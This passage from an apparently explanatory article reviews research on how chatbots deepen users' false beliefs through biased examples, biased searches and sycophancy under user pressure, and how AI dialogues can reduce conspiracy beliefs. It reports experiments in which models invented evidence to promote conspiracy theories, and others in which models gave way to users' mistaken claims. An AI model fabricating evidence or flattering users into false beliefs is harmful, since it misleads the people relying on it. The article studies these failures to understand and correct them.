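Between the first and third rounds, average confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 points with ordinary GPT-5.1. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 points with random examples. The people who saw random examples also found the rule most often. About 70% of them still hadn't found it, but they had seen examples that didn't fit their guesses.

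Even a perfectly logical user would be misled if she assumed that the chatbot picks examples at random from the real rule. Suppose that all the numbers lie between 2 and 100. Then 48 sets fit her guess, "even numbers going up by two", and 125,000 fit the real rule, "any even numbers". She will think that 8-10-12 has a probability of 1 in 48 if her guess is right and 1 in 125,000 if any even numbers will do, so she gives the example a likelihood ratio of about 2,600 in favour of her guess. The correct ratio is 1, because the confirming chatbot would have picked an example of her guess either way. An example picked at random from the real rule would almost certainly have contradicted her guess.

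Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result. Let h be a possible rule, d₀ the first example, and d₁ an example that the chatbot draws from the rule the user has just guessed. If users choose their guesses in proportion to how strongly they believe them, then on average:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The left side is the average belief in a rule after the new example, and the right side is the belief before it. Across many users, the chatbot's examples occur exactly as often as the users would have expected, so the group learns nothing. But each user keeps seeing examples of their own guess and becomes more certain of it.

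Every example in the experiment followed the real rule, so selection alone misled participants, as with the factual sycophant. Praise doesn't seem to have been necessary either. Participants did no better with ordinary GPT-5.1 than with the version instructed to flatter them, although the paper doesn't report a direct test of the difference.

The comparison between random and ordinary examples is the strongest result. The difference between the confirming and disconfirming versions, 8.4% against 14.1%, could easily be due to chance. More people dropped out of the random group than out of the others, but even if a fifth of that group had left without finding the rule, its success rate would still be about 24%. The task took about five minutes, and participants had little reason to care about the answer. People who have spent weeks on a theory may react differently to examples that contradict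 it.

### A search in the middle of a spiral

The wording of a question can imply an answer. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) gives the example "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?", which assumes that eating them is harmful, and the neutral version "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) cites earlier research in which AI search tools tended to give answers that matched the bias implied by the question.

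In a long conversation, this bias can build up before anyone runs a search. Suppose that Marta and her chatbot have begun to call her lottery pattern "bonus-ball resonance". When she asks whether other people have studied it, the chatbot writes a query from the words in its context:

- **Biased query:** "bonus-ball resonance winning pattern evidence"
- **Neutral query:** "can past lottery draws predict the next bonus ball"

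The biased query is likely to find nothing because nobody else uses the term "resonance", including the statisticians who have shown that lottery draws are independent. The chatbot can then truthfully report that there is no published research on bonus-ball resonance, and Marta may take this as a sign that her discovery is new. But a search for an invented term would find nothing whether or not the pattern existed, so the result has a likelihood ratio of 1.

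An empty result from the neutral query would be much more informative. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone would have published evidence of the pattern if it were real, and a 10% chance if it weren't. Finding no such evidence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. If Marta is 80% sure of her pattern, this should lower her belief to about 47%. The neutral query would probably also find explanations of why past draws don't affect future ones.

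The biased query might instead find a few pages by people who believe something similar. These would be equivalent to the sites that wrote about an "engineered famine". If chatbots have suggested the same phrase to other users, those users' posts may look like independent discoveries. The search could even find one of Marta's own posts.

The chatbot then summarises the results and may again favour her view. Its summary is added to the context and supplies more terms for the next search. Marta may now believe she has checked her theory, although every query was worded as if it were true.

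### How models search when the user has guessed wrong

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested part of this process directly. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events, then gave models a search tool and questions to answer. In one set of tests, the user added a wrong guess to the question. The user might ask who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables", name the wrong person, and ask the model to check. Each collection contained evidence for both the right and the wrong answer.

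The guess lowered the accuracy of six of the nine models with usable results, compared with the same questions without a guess:

| Model | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points | Where the problem mainly appeared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | Its searches found evidence for the right answer less often |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | Its searches found evidence for the right answer less often |
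| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | It opened documents supporting the right answer less often |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | It often answered wrongly even after opening such a document |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | It often answered wrongly even after opening such a document |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | It often answered wrongly even after opening such a document |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | No detectable loss | |

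The results for the two GPT models most resemble the problem in Marta's search. When the question included a wrong guess, GPT-5.6 Luna's chance of finding any document that supported the right answer fell by 55.5 percentage points. It tended to repeat the guessed name in its queries, and the search tool ranked documents by matching words. Xiao and Yu couldn't separate the effect of this repetition from any preference the model had for confirming evidence, but the result for a user would be the same either way.

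Three Claude models avoided the error completely, so a wrong guess doesn't have to spoil a search. But this user said they were unsure and asked for a check, which made it easy for a model to disagree. A user in a spiral may have insisted on the answer for weeks.

Other tests by Xiao and Yu suggest that a long history can make a model less likely to change direction. Before some searches, they filled the model's context with ten earlier steps that had followed a false trail. Qwen3-Next moved to a more productive line of search in every trial without any history, in 87% of trials after an equally long but neutral history, and in only 23.5% after the false trail. The false trail also made seven other models less likely to change direction, but only by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points. Telling the models that another assistant had done the earlier work made no detectable difference.

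The order of the results also mattered. Nine of the ten models gave the wrong answer 7.6 to 66 points more often when a document supporting it was placed above one supporting the right answer than when the order was reversed. When the models instead received the full text of all the evidence at the start, the order had little detectable effect on most of them. That task was easier in several respects, but the result suggests that a model may do better if it reads the documents in full before settling on an answer.

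These tests used documents of about 18 words each and conversations with a single question. No published experiment seems to have put a chatbot with live web search into a long delusional conversation and recorded what it searched for. Chat logs from real spirals don't provide this evidence either, because they lack the hidden messages that usually hold search results. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), an audit of five AI search systems, used ordinary factual questions from Google users. It leaves experiments on how such answers affect users' trust and decisions to future work.

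### Writing better queries

Asking users to correct their own searches has only a limited effect. When Leung and Urminsky had some people run a second search on caffeine, those people's final beliefs remained just as closely tied to their original ones. In another study, before searching, people considered how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs. This roughly halved the gap between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks. Someone deep in a spiral would probably find this exercise harder, because it requires imagining that the central belief might be wrong.

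Changing the search tool worked better. In one study, researchers built two chatbots to answer questions about age and mental ability. One gave the most relevant answer, and the other also covered opposing views. The broader answers shifted people's average belief from 3.40 to 3.98, towards a more favourable view of ageing minds, and people found them just as useful and relevant. An AI version of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, reworded some queries on its own, changing "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons", but it did so inconsistently. The narrow search effect still appeared when people used it to ask about caffeine.

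These studies measured how far beliefs moved, not whether they became more accurate. A balanced answer makes sense for nuclear energy, where informed people disagree, but a search for "lottery prediction pros and cons" could make Marta's theory look like one side of a legitimate debate. Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that broader results can expose some users to more misinformation. Asking whether a factual claim is true and how anyone has tested it is better than asking for arguments on both sides.

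Another remedy is to tell the model to look for evidence against its current answer. Xiao and Yu tested this instruction and another that told models to read at least one source for each possible answer. Both GPT models became more accurate as they found or opened more of the evidence they had missed. The instruction to seek contrary evidence raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23.0 points and GLM-5's by 30.1. But MiniMax M2.5 became 10.5 points less accurate, even though it opened contrary evidence 7.0 points more often. Telling a model to search differently may do little if it fails after reading the right document.

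Models can also fail to challenge their own ideas when no user is involved. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a version of Wason's puzzle and found that they often tested examples that fitted their current guess. Two techniques from human psychology helped the six models that reason at length before answering. The first is an instruction to try an example opposite in some respect to the last one, and the second is an instruction to work out another rule covering everything the original rule excludes. Together they raised these models' average success rate from 42% to about 56%. For the five models that answered directly, the first technique raised the average from 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%. All eleven are older models, so newer ones may need less help.

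Contradicting a guess may also be less useful than ignoring it. In the experiment by Batista and Griffiths, examples chosen to contradict people's guesses led them to the rule about half as often as random examples did, probably because a contradicting example still depends on the guess. The set 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but suggests "goes up by the same amount each time", which is also wrong. Similarly, a search for "bonus-ball resonance debunked" still uses Marta's invented term and would probably miss the statisticians' work.

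This supports having a separate process write the query without seeing the conversation. It might receive only the statement "a rule can predict whether the next bonus ball will be odd or even nine times in ten", without Marta's name for the rule, her excitement or the chatbot's earlier praise. The experiment on false trails suggests that the history has to be absent, since telling models that someone else had produced it made no detectable difference. Allan Brooks did something similar by hand when he described his theory to Gemini as the work of a hypothetical person.

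No one seems to have published a test of this design. Its weak point is that a person or program has to extract the claim from the conversation. If the chatbot does this, it may pass on "bonus-ball resonance predicts lottery draws", and the new process will run the same poor search. Asking for a prediction in ordinary words, with a number that a test could contradict, would make this less likely. The software could also show Marta the query with the results, so she could see what it had checked.

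## Dialogues that argue people out of conspiracy beliefs

People who look for evidence on their own tend to word the search around what they already believe. Researchers have also had a chatbot supply the evidence, with instructions to disagree, and belief fell by more than earlier research on corrections would suggest. The participants held conspiracy theories, many about public events such as the moon landing, and talked to the chatbot for minutes. As far as anyone knows, none of them had spent weeks building the theory with a chatbot, so these experiments are close to a best case for facts delivered in conversation.

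### The original experiments

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them. A model condensed each answer into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model prompted with their reasons and instructed to talk them out of the belief, and rated the statement again. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic.

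Confidence fell by about 20% of its starting value, so someone who began at 80 would typically end at about 64. In *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, a Slovenian version of an essay for MIT Technology Review, Costello, Pennycook and Rand add that the conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average and that about a quarter of participants no longer believed the theory at the end. Two months later, participants were as doubtful as they had been right after the conversation. Belief in conspiracy theories the chatbot hadn't discussed also fell.

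In the essay's example, a chatbot responds to an argument often made by people who think the September 11 attacks were staged, that jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. The chatbot agreed, but added that it burns hot enough to take away more than half of steel's strength, which is enough to bring down a tower. Once the believer knows this, unmelted steel is no longer much evidence against the ordinary account, and the objection's likelihood ratio moves close to 1. The Los Angeles Times' *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (2024) describes a participant who believed that someone had killed Princess Diana so that Prince Charles could remarry. The chatbot pointed out that he waited eight years to do so.

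Rebuttals this specific seem to work better than general appeals to be sceptical. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best* covers an analysis by Stasielowicz that found larger effects when an intervention examined a theory's own dates and numbers, and when it offered another explanation of the events. The finding about alternative explanations matches the warehouse fire experiments.

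The chatbot also seems to have persuaded people honestly. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

In 2026, the journal Science attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper and its published analysis applied the screening rules inconsistently, and that a coding error put stray rows into the public data. Costello and colleagues originally reported 2,190 believers. Their corrected archive, posted in September 2026, has 2,044 in the main analyses and shows the same drop in belief of about 20%, still present after two months. The two-month result comes only from the first of the two experiments, which had 748 participants after screening. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science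 flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students have reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments, so the errors are not a strong reason to doubt the main finding.

The finding's significance is more open to dispute. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton calls the study an important step, but argues that the needs that drew people to the theories remain. Most participants also still believed their theory afterwards, though less firmly.

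### Facts or rapport

A patient, polite chatbot that seems neutral might persuade people for reasons that have little to do with its evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested this by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Their first experiment randomly assigned 1,290 believers to eight versions. Four of these differed in the instructions that governed what GPT-4 wrote:

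| Version | Instruction to the chatbot | Participants | Average fall in belief, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Persuade, with reasons and evidence | 333 | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| Just the facts | Inform instead of persuading, with relevant facts and counterarguments | 127 | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| Concise | Persuade in as few words as possible | 137 | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
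| No facts | Persuade without evidence, counterargument or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

Only the version without facts did clearly worse than the baseline. Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7% ended below it in that version, compared with 16.5% in the baseline. The other four versions announced the chatbot's persuasive aim, presented the exchange as a debate, or changed how the researchers measured belief. In these versions, belief fell by 9.1 to 13.3 points, and none differed detectably from the baseline.

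Despite the similar results, the versions may have differed in effectiveness, because each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half the baseline effect. The higher figure for concise replies is therefore no reason to think that brevity helps. But the concise chatbot wrote about half as many words as the baseline one and made about a third fewer factual claims, so its result makes it unlikely that the effect depends on overwhelming people with text.

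The researchers had another model score the first message from the chatbot that didn't use facts. In 91% of these messages, the chatbot acknowledged the participant's feelings or asked them to think of the people affected, such as the victims of September 11. It scored as high on rapport as the baseline chatbot but reduced belief only about a third as much. The chatbot that just gave the facts scored much lower on rapport but reduced belief about as much as the baseline. The scores measure the chatbots' language, not its effect on participants, but together with the changes in belief they are good evidence that warmth was neither enough nor necessary to match the baseline's reduction in belief.

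Rapport may therefore matter less than the therapy trials might suggest, but the situations differ. The researchers paid participants to stay in the conversation and read the rebuttal. A user who has spent weeks with a flattering chatbot can close the window, and rapport may determine whether they read any facts. The researchers also removed facts, sources and reasoning together, so they couldn't tell which mattered most.

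In a second experiment, with 903 believers and the newer GPT-5.2, conversations reduced belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points in a control group that talked about something else. A third group received one tailored message instead of a conversation, and belief fell by 11.8 points. After adjusting for the control group, the message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect. A friend might therefore be able to help someone who won't sit through a debate by sending one well-prepared message, provided the friend can find the evidence.

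In *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, Costello and colleagues report that the message reduced belief by a comparable amount when participants thought a person had written it. In data pooled from three experiments, each extra point on a seven-point scale of trust in AI was associated with about 2.1 points more belief change, but the conversation still lowered belief by about 10.7 points among people with low trust.

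### When the chatbot argues for the conspiracy

A chatbot that can lower belief with facts might also raise it with claims that only look like facts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their confidence in it between 25 and 75, and talked to a chatbot that argued either for or against it. In all but one experiment, the chatbot's instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

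| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False share of its claims for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with nearly all safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, required to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
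| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

On average, standard GPT-4o was about as good at creating belief as at reducing it. But with the unguarded version, large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. Of these, 16% moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Participants also thought the chatbot arguing for the theory was more collaborative and gave stronger arguments and more new information, though they didn't find it less biased. Their trust in AI rose more as well. People's sense that they learned something from a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to whether it was true.

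The accuracy rule, which required the chatbot to use only truthful arguments, cut the effect of arguing for a theory by about two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against one roughly intact. Part of the reduction came from the 14.8% of conversations in which GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The rule also weakened the effect when GPT-4o did argue for the theory, to about 7.6 points, or 64% of the effect without the rule.

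That remaining effect is the human counterpart of the factual sycophant. The chatbot could still emphasise suggestive facts and leave out their context, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. A fact-checker who tests each sentence would find little to object to. However, Costello and colleagues ran the accuracy experiment separately from the others and didn't preregister its analysis, so the size of the reduction is less certain than its direction.

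When instructed to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 (not in the table) argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. It did this without an added accuracy rule, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always did as instructed. Developers can evidently build a model that resists an instruction to mislead, at least when the theory is well known and the instruction is this blatant.

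### Correcting what a chatbot has just taught

The researchers couldn't ethically leave people with new false beliefs, so everyone who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. A new copy of GPT-4o, given the whole transcript and the first chatbot's instructions, then rebutted each false claim.

One participant was initially 49% sure that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. After talking to standard GPT-4o, which supplied invented evidence, they were 99% sure. After the correction, they were 10% sure. On average, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 points in the second. In the first experiment, average belief ended 5.8 points below where it had started.

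This experiment is the closest in this section to a grounding intervention in a spiral, because a chatbot had created the belief and outside information reversed it. It also bears on the idea of a fresh-context check, because the correcting model found the errors even though it had read the misleading conversation. A model may be able to work with a misleading history if its only task is to look for false claims in it. However, these conversations were short, with participants sending only four or five messages on average.

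The belief was minutes old, however, and participants had good reason to drop it once the researchers told them that the chatbot might have deceived them. A user in a spiral gets no such notice from a source with inside knowledge. Everyone who heard the case for a theory also received both the notice and the rebuttal, so the experiment can't separate their effects. If the notice caused most of the drop in belief, an ordinary fact-check would reduce belief less.

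In the experiment with newer models, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguing against a theory lowered the share who would post in favour of it by 23.9 percentage points. Arguing for one raised it by only 8.8 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.5 with Grok 4, and either increase could be due to chance. People may come to believe a theory without becoming more willing to say so in public, which gives friends and family less opportunity to object.

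### More facts, more errors

Facts can also persuade people on political issues. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. They compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Instructing the models to supply facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the models were simply told to be persuasive. Strategies that led the models to make more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive.

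The same instruction made the models less accurate. It lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Telling a model to fabricate evidence made it less accurate without making it detectably more persuasive, so the errors may be a side effect of producing so many claims. The table of models arguing for conspiracies fits this explanation, since Claude Opus 4.6 made far fewer false claims than Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4 and raised belief at least as much.

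In the 2024 audit, GPT-4 Turbo gave accurate facts about conspiracy theories, but these results suggest that a debunking chatbot could start making mistakes when pressed to produce many facts. That would be particularly harmful in a spiral, since a user who catches one invented fact has a reason to dismiss the rest.

The political effects also faded faster. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained after a month, whereas participants in the conspiracy experiments were still just as doubtful of the conspiracy after two months. Opinions on policy may revert more easily than specific beliefs about what happened, but nobody has directly compared the two.

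### How a spiral differs

The chatbots in these experiments disagreed with participants because researchers had instructed them to. A chatbot in a spiral has no such instruction, and its context contains many messages in which it has already agreed with the user. Changing the instruction made GPT-4o raise belief instead of lowering it. The instruction needn't be aggressive, because telling the chatbot to inform people and supply counterarguments worked as well as telling it to persuade them, as far as the experiment could detect. An app could run a separate model with that instruction.

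A correction from a separate model would not change the user's history with the original chatbot. Marta could read an excellent rebuttal and take it back to the chatbot that has praised her for weeks, as Allan Brooks did with Gemini's objections. Participants in the conspiracy experiments had no relationship with the chatbot and no second chatbot defending the theory, so even the two-month result is weak evidence about whether a correction would last in a spiral.

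The simulations of sycophantic chatbots give a rough idea of when it might. With a fully sycophantic factual bot, a false belief tended to grow if it started above a tipping point of 71%. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, the conversation lowered belief by about 13 points more than the control, and the effect didn't detectably depend on how sure people were beforehand. If the ratings work like probabilities, a user at 80% would drop to 67%, below the tipping point, but a user at 99% would drop only to 86%.

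Famous conspiracy theories also come with decades of published rebuttals. In New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, David Rand says the model is good at pulling this material together. He and his colleagues therefore tried a harder case, theories about events that had only just happened. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* covers the first experiment, with 789 adults in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. A second followed the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The chatbot reduced belief even though it said when there was too little information to draw a conclusion. Published rebuttals of the exact theory are therefore not essential, although journalists and investigators were producing facts about these public events every day.

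No journalist is investigating Marta's rule, but a model can still test it on past results. Brooks's mathematics would be harder to test, because a model would have to read the work and recognise that it had no substance. The accuracy rule may also be weaker here. GPT-4o could argue against a famous theory because its training data included the facts, but that data contains no assessment of a theory that exists in only one conversation.

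### Answering the user's own reasons

The best reply to these objections is that tailoring should help especially with a private theory. A general article about lotteries would address none of Marta's reasons for believing hers. A chatbot could first ask for those reasons and then answer each one, including the rule's six correct predictions in a row, the statistician's silence and her usual chatbot's praise. It could do this even if nobody had published a rebuttal of her theory.

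Perhaps a good part of what conversation adds is the chance to respond to someone's reasons. Participants in *Just the Facts* whose belief fell mostly credited facts and logic that addressed their own claims. A comparison between experiments also fits this explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a standard 200-word message, whereas a conversation in *Just the Facts* was only about a quarter more effective than a single message tailored to the participant. The topics, models and messages all differed, though, so this explanation is a guess.

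The idea that tailoring makes these dialogues persuasive is popular, but few studies have tested it directly. Every version in *Just the Facts* could respond to the participant's own account, so the experiment can't show what tailoring contributes. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about participants in advance, including in some cases their explanations of their views, persuasion rose by only 0.43 percentage points on average. Their models could already learn people's reasons during the conversation, which may explain the small effect.

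A spiral also makes tailoring harder. Participants in the experiments wrote a few sentences of reasons, and the list stayed short. Marta's chatbot can supply a new reason every time she loses an old one, so it would make sense to start with her trust in the chatbot, because her other reasons depend on it. There is plenty of published evidence that chatbots flatter their users, even if there is none about her rule.

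Marta would also have more to lose than a typical participant. Among people who said their conspiracy theory was very important to their worldview, conversations with evidence lowered belief by 8.0 points in the first *Just the Facts* experiment. In the second, the effect relative to the control was 9.8 points for important beliefs and 14.7 for others, a difference that could be due to chance. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, found that conversations also reduced belief in theories deeply rooted in religious and ethnic prejudice. Evidence can evidently help even when people are deeply committed to a theory. But people who believe a theory about the Kennedy assassination usually didn't come up with it themselves, and they can abandon it without also abandoning the idea that they are geniuses.

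A correcting chatbot for such a user should probably give a few facts that they can check themselves. The results for the concise version in *Just the Facts* don't suggest that this would make the chatbot much less persuasive, and giving fewer facts leaves the model fewer chances to make something up. For Marta, a good first fact would be the rule's record over all 200 draws.

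## Whether a chatbot keeps to the evidence when the user disputes it

A correction delivered through a chatbot can change what the user believes only if it first changes what the chatbot writes. Suppose Marta's chatbot runs a search and adds to its context three articles on how lotteries test their machines. The context already holds 300 messages in which the chatbot praised her pattern. Marta then writes that her cousin works for the lottery and says the tests are just for show. The chatbot's next reply depends on whether the articles or the rest of the conversation influences it more.

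Researchers call it in-context updating when a model revises its answer in response to information in its context. User pressure is a user's assertion, doubt or appeal to authority that pushes a model away from the evidence in its context. The articles and the cousin's remark are both new information in the context, so making the model less responsive to the cousin may also make it less responsive to the articles.

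Good evidence can be very effective when nobody disputes it. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) examined 33 cases in which a Qwen model from Alibaba had made an unsupported claim. The model withdrew the claim in all 33 cases when given evidence that ruled it out, but never when given an uninformative message of the same length. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) likewise found that models shown their earlier answer without new evidence repeated it in 84% to 95% of the cases where they committed to an answer.

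### Climate evidence and a user who objects

Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, tested what happens when the user does argue. They took 770 claims from two editions of the US National Climate Assessment, a government report in which experts rate their confidence in each finding as very high, high, medium or low. They asked 19 open models, with between 0.27 and 32 billion parameters, to choose the experts' rating. The models saw one of four amounts of text:

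1. The claim alone.
2. The claim and a summary of the evidence for it.
3. The same text plus a section on uncertainties and research gaps.
4. All of this plus the experts' explanation of their confidence rating.

In some versions the user also pressed for a wrong rating by claiming to know the field, by doubting the right rating, or by citing other researchers. The wrong rating was always at the far end of the scale, so if the experts had high confidence, the user argued for low. When citing other researchers, the user wrote that several of them considered the evidence "actually quite limited" and told the model to rate the claim accordingly.

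Mistral-7B, a small model from the French company Mistral, chose the right rating for 52.9% of the claims when it saw only the claim and the user applied no pressure. Under the appeal to authority it got 4.3% right, or about 33 claims out of 770. Adding evidence restored much of its accuracy, but the results for other models were less encouraging:

| Accuracy under an appeal to authority | Claim alone | With evidence | With research gaps added | With confidence explanation added |
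|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

The experts rated 53.9% of the claims "high", so a model that always answered "high" would have scored slightly better than Mistral-7B did without pressure. The improvement in the last column is also less impressive because the experts' explanation often states the rating in words. Mistral-7B still got about four in ten claims wrong when given that explanation.

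A chatbot that resists one kind of pressure may give in easily to another. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B lost only 3.5 points of accuracy under the appeal to authority when it saw the claim alone, but its accuracy fell from 31.8% to 14.7% when the user expressed doubt. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found a similar difference between model families. Objections that contained no argument swayed Llama-3.1-8B in 38.6% of cases and Mistral-7B in 10.7%.

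Larger models weren't consistently more resistant. Google's Gemma-3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters got every claim wrong under the appeal to authority, while the smallest, with 0.27 billion, scored 54.2% with or without the appeal. It would score almost exactly the same by always answering "high", so its answers may have depended little on the prompt.

### Why honest uncertainty can help the user's case

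For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the section on research gaps lowered accuracy by nearly five points. Koneru and colleagues suggest that statements of uncertainty without an overall judgement make it easier for a model to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour. This is plausible because the user in the test complains that the evidence is limited, and the next section lists its limitations.

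But the model can infer very little from the existence of a section on gaps, because every main finding in the assessments has one, including findings in which the experts have very high confidence. The section is equally probable whether confidence is high or low, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The seriousness of the gaps matters, and the experts assess it when they explain their confidence.

The same problem could arise in Marta's conversation. A careful article that concludes the draws are random might include the caveat that no inspection can rule out every fault in a drawing machine. The chatbot could quote this caveat accurately as support for her pattern. Honest sources contain many such caveats, so a checker should put the source's overall conclusion next to them.

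This explanation is plausible but unproven. For Gemma-3-12B, the ordinary evidence summary lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, more than the research gaps did. Mistral-7B's small drop after the gaps were added amounts to about 18 claims, and the study reports no margins of error for these accuracy figures.

All three pressure messages also ended with an instruction to "rate it accordingly." Some models may have been obeying that instruction instead of changing their assessment. Users in spirals give instructions too, but the results probably overstate how much disagreement alone would change these models' ratings.

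### When a source contradicts the user

Newer and much stronger models seem at first to behave better. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested two versions of GPT-5.6, called Terra and Luna, along with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on difficult multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The researchers kept the questions that a model answered correctly, then added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong answer. The sentence attributed that answer to the user, someone the user had asked, an expert, a textbook or several independent sources. In another version, the model called a lookup tool that returned the wrong answer.

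The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it was only the user's belief. They also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate, such as right 90% of the time instead of 20%. But they followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a third party with no credentials.

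In another test, the user and a source such as a professor supported different wrong answers. When the models changed their answer, they usually sided with the source, often by a large margin. This result leaves out cases where a model kept its original answer. It also can't show whether a source that supports the correct answer would stop a model from giving in to a mistaken user, because the user and the source were both wrong.

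Information from the lookup tool was particularly persuasive, but most models' answers shifted nearly as far when the user merely reported what the tool had returned. This is a serious weakness in a spiral. Marta could write that she had run her rule through a statistics program and that it was right nine times in ten. The chatbot might give this almost as much weight as a test it had run itself, even if she had misread the output or another chatbot had invented it. An app can tell a real tool result from a user's report because the real result arrives through a separate channel, but the model's answer seems to depend mainly on where the text is said to come from.

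Shapira and colleagues also checked whether the models were adjusting their answers to please the reader. In some trials they told the models that the user would see the answer, and in others that only a private grader would see it and score it for accuracy. A user's wrong belief had about the same effect either way. Separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would read the answer. At least in these short tests, the models seem to have treated the user's claim as information, even when the user wouldn't see the answer.

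### How much should a model give way?

To compare resistance to users with openness to evidence, the researchers added questions that the models had initially answered wrongly, and had the user or a trusted source support the correct answer. With these questions making up half of the set, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the source's answer 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 was much better at resisting users but also much less willing to accept a trusted source, including when the source was right.

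Neither 27% nor 98% is obviously the right rate. Suppose a model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, and a source that is right with probability *r* supports a different answer. If the source makes mistakes independently of the model and all wrong answers are equally plausible, the odds of the source's answer compared with the model's are:

(1 − p)/p × r/(1 − r)

The model should switch only if these odds exceed 1, which happens when the source's accuracy, *r*, is greater than the model's confidence, *p*. A model that is 70% sure should follow a source that is right 90% of the time, because the odds are about 3.9 to 1 in the source's favour. A model that is 95% sure should keep its answer against the same source, because the odds are only about 0.5 to 1. Opus 5's low rate might therefore be reasonable if it was very sure of its answers and its confidence was justified.

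The researchers acknowledge that models may differ in how firmly they hold their first answers, which could explain the contrast between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They therefore also tested each model with and without an instruction against sycophancy. In one version, they told the model not to change its answer "merely because the user pushes back." The instructions mentioned only the user, but they made the models less likely to adopt the trusted source's answer as well as the user's. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 for the four frontier models. It was 0.90 for the open models, where the researchers also tried adjusting the model's internal activity directly.

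### Removing a thousand weights

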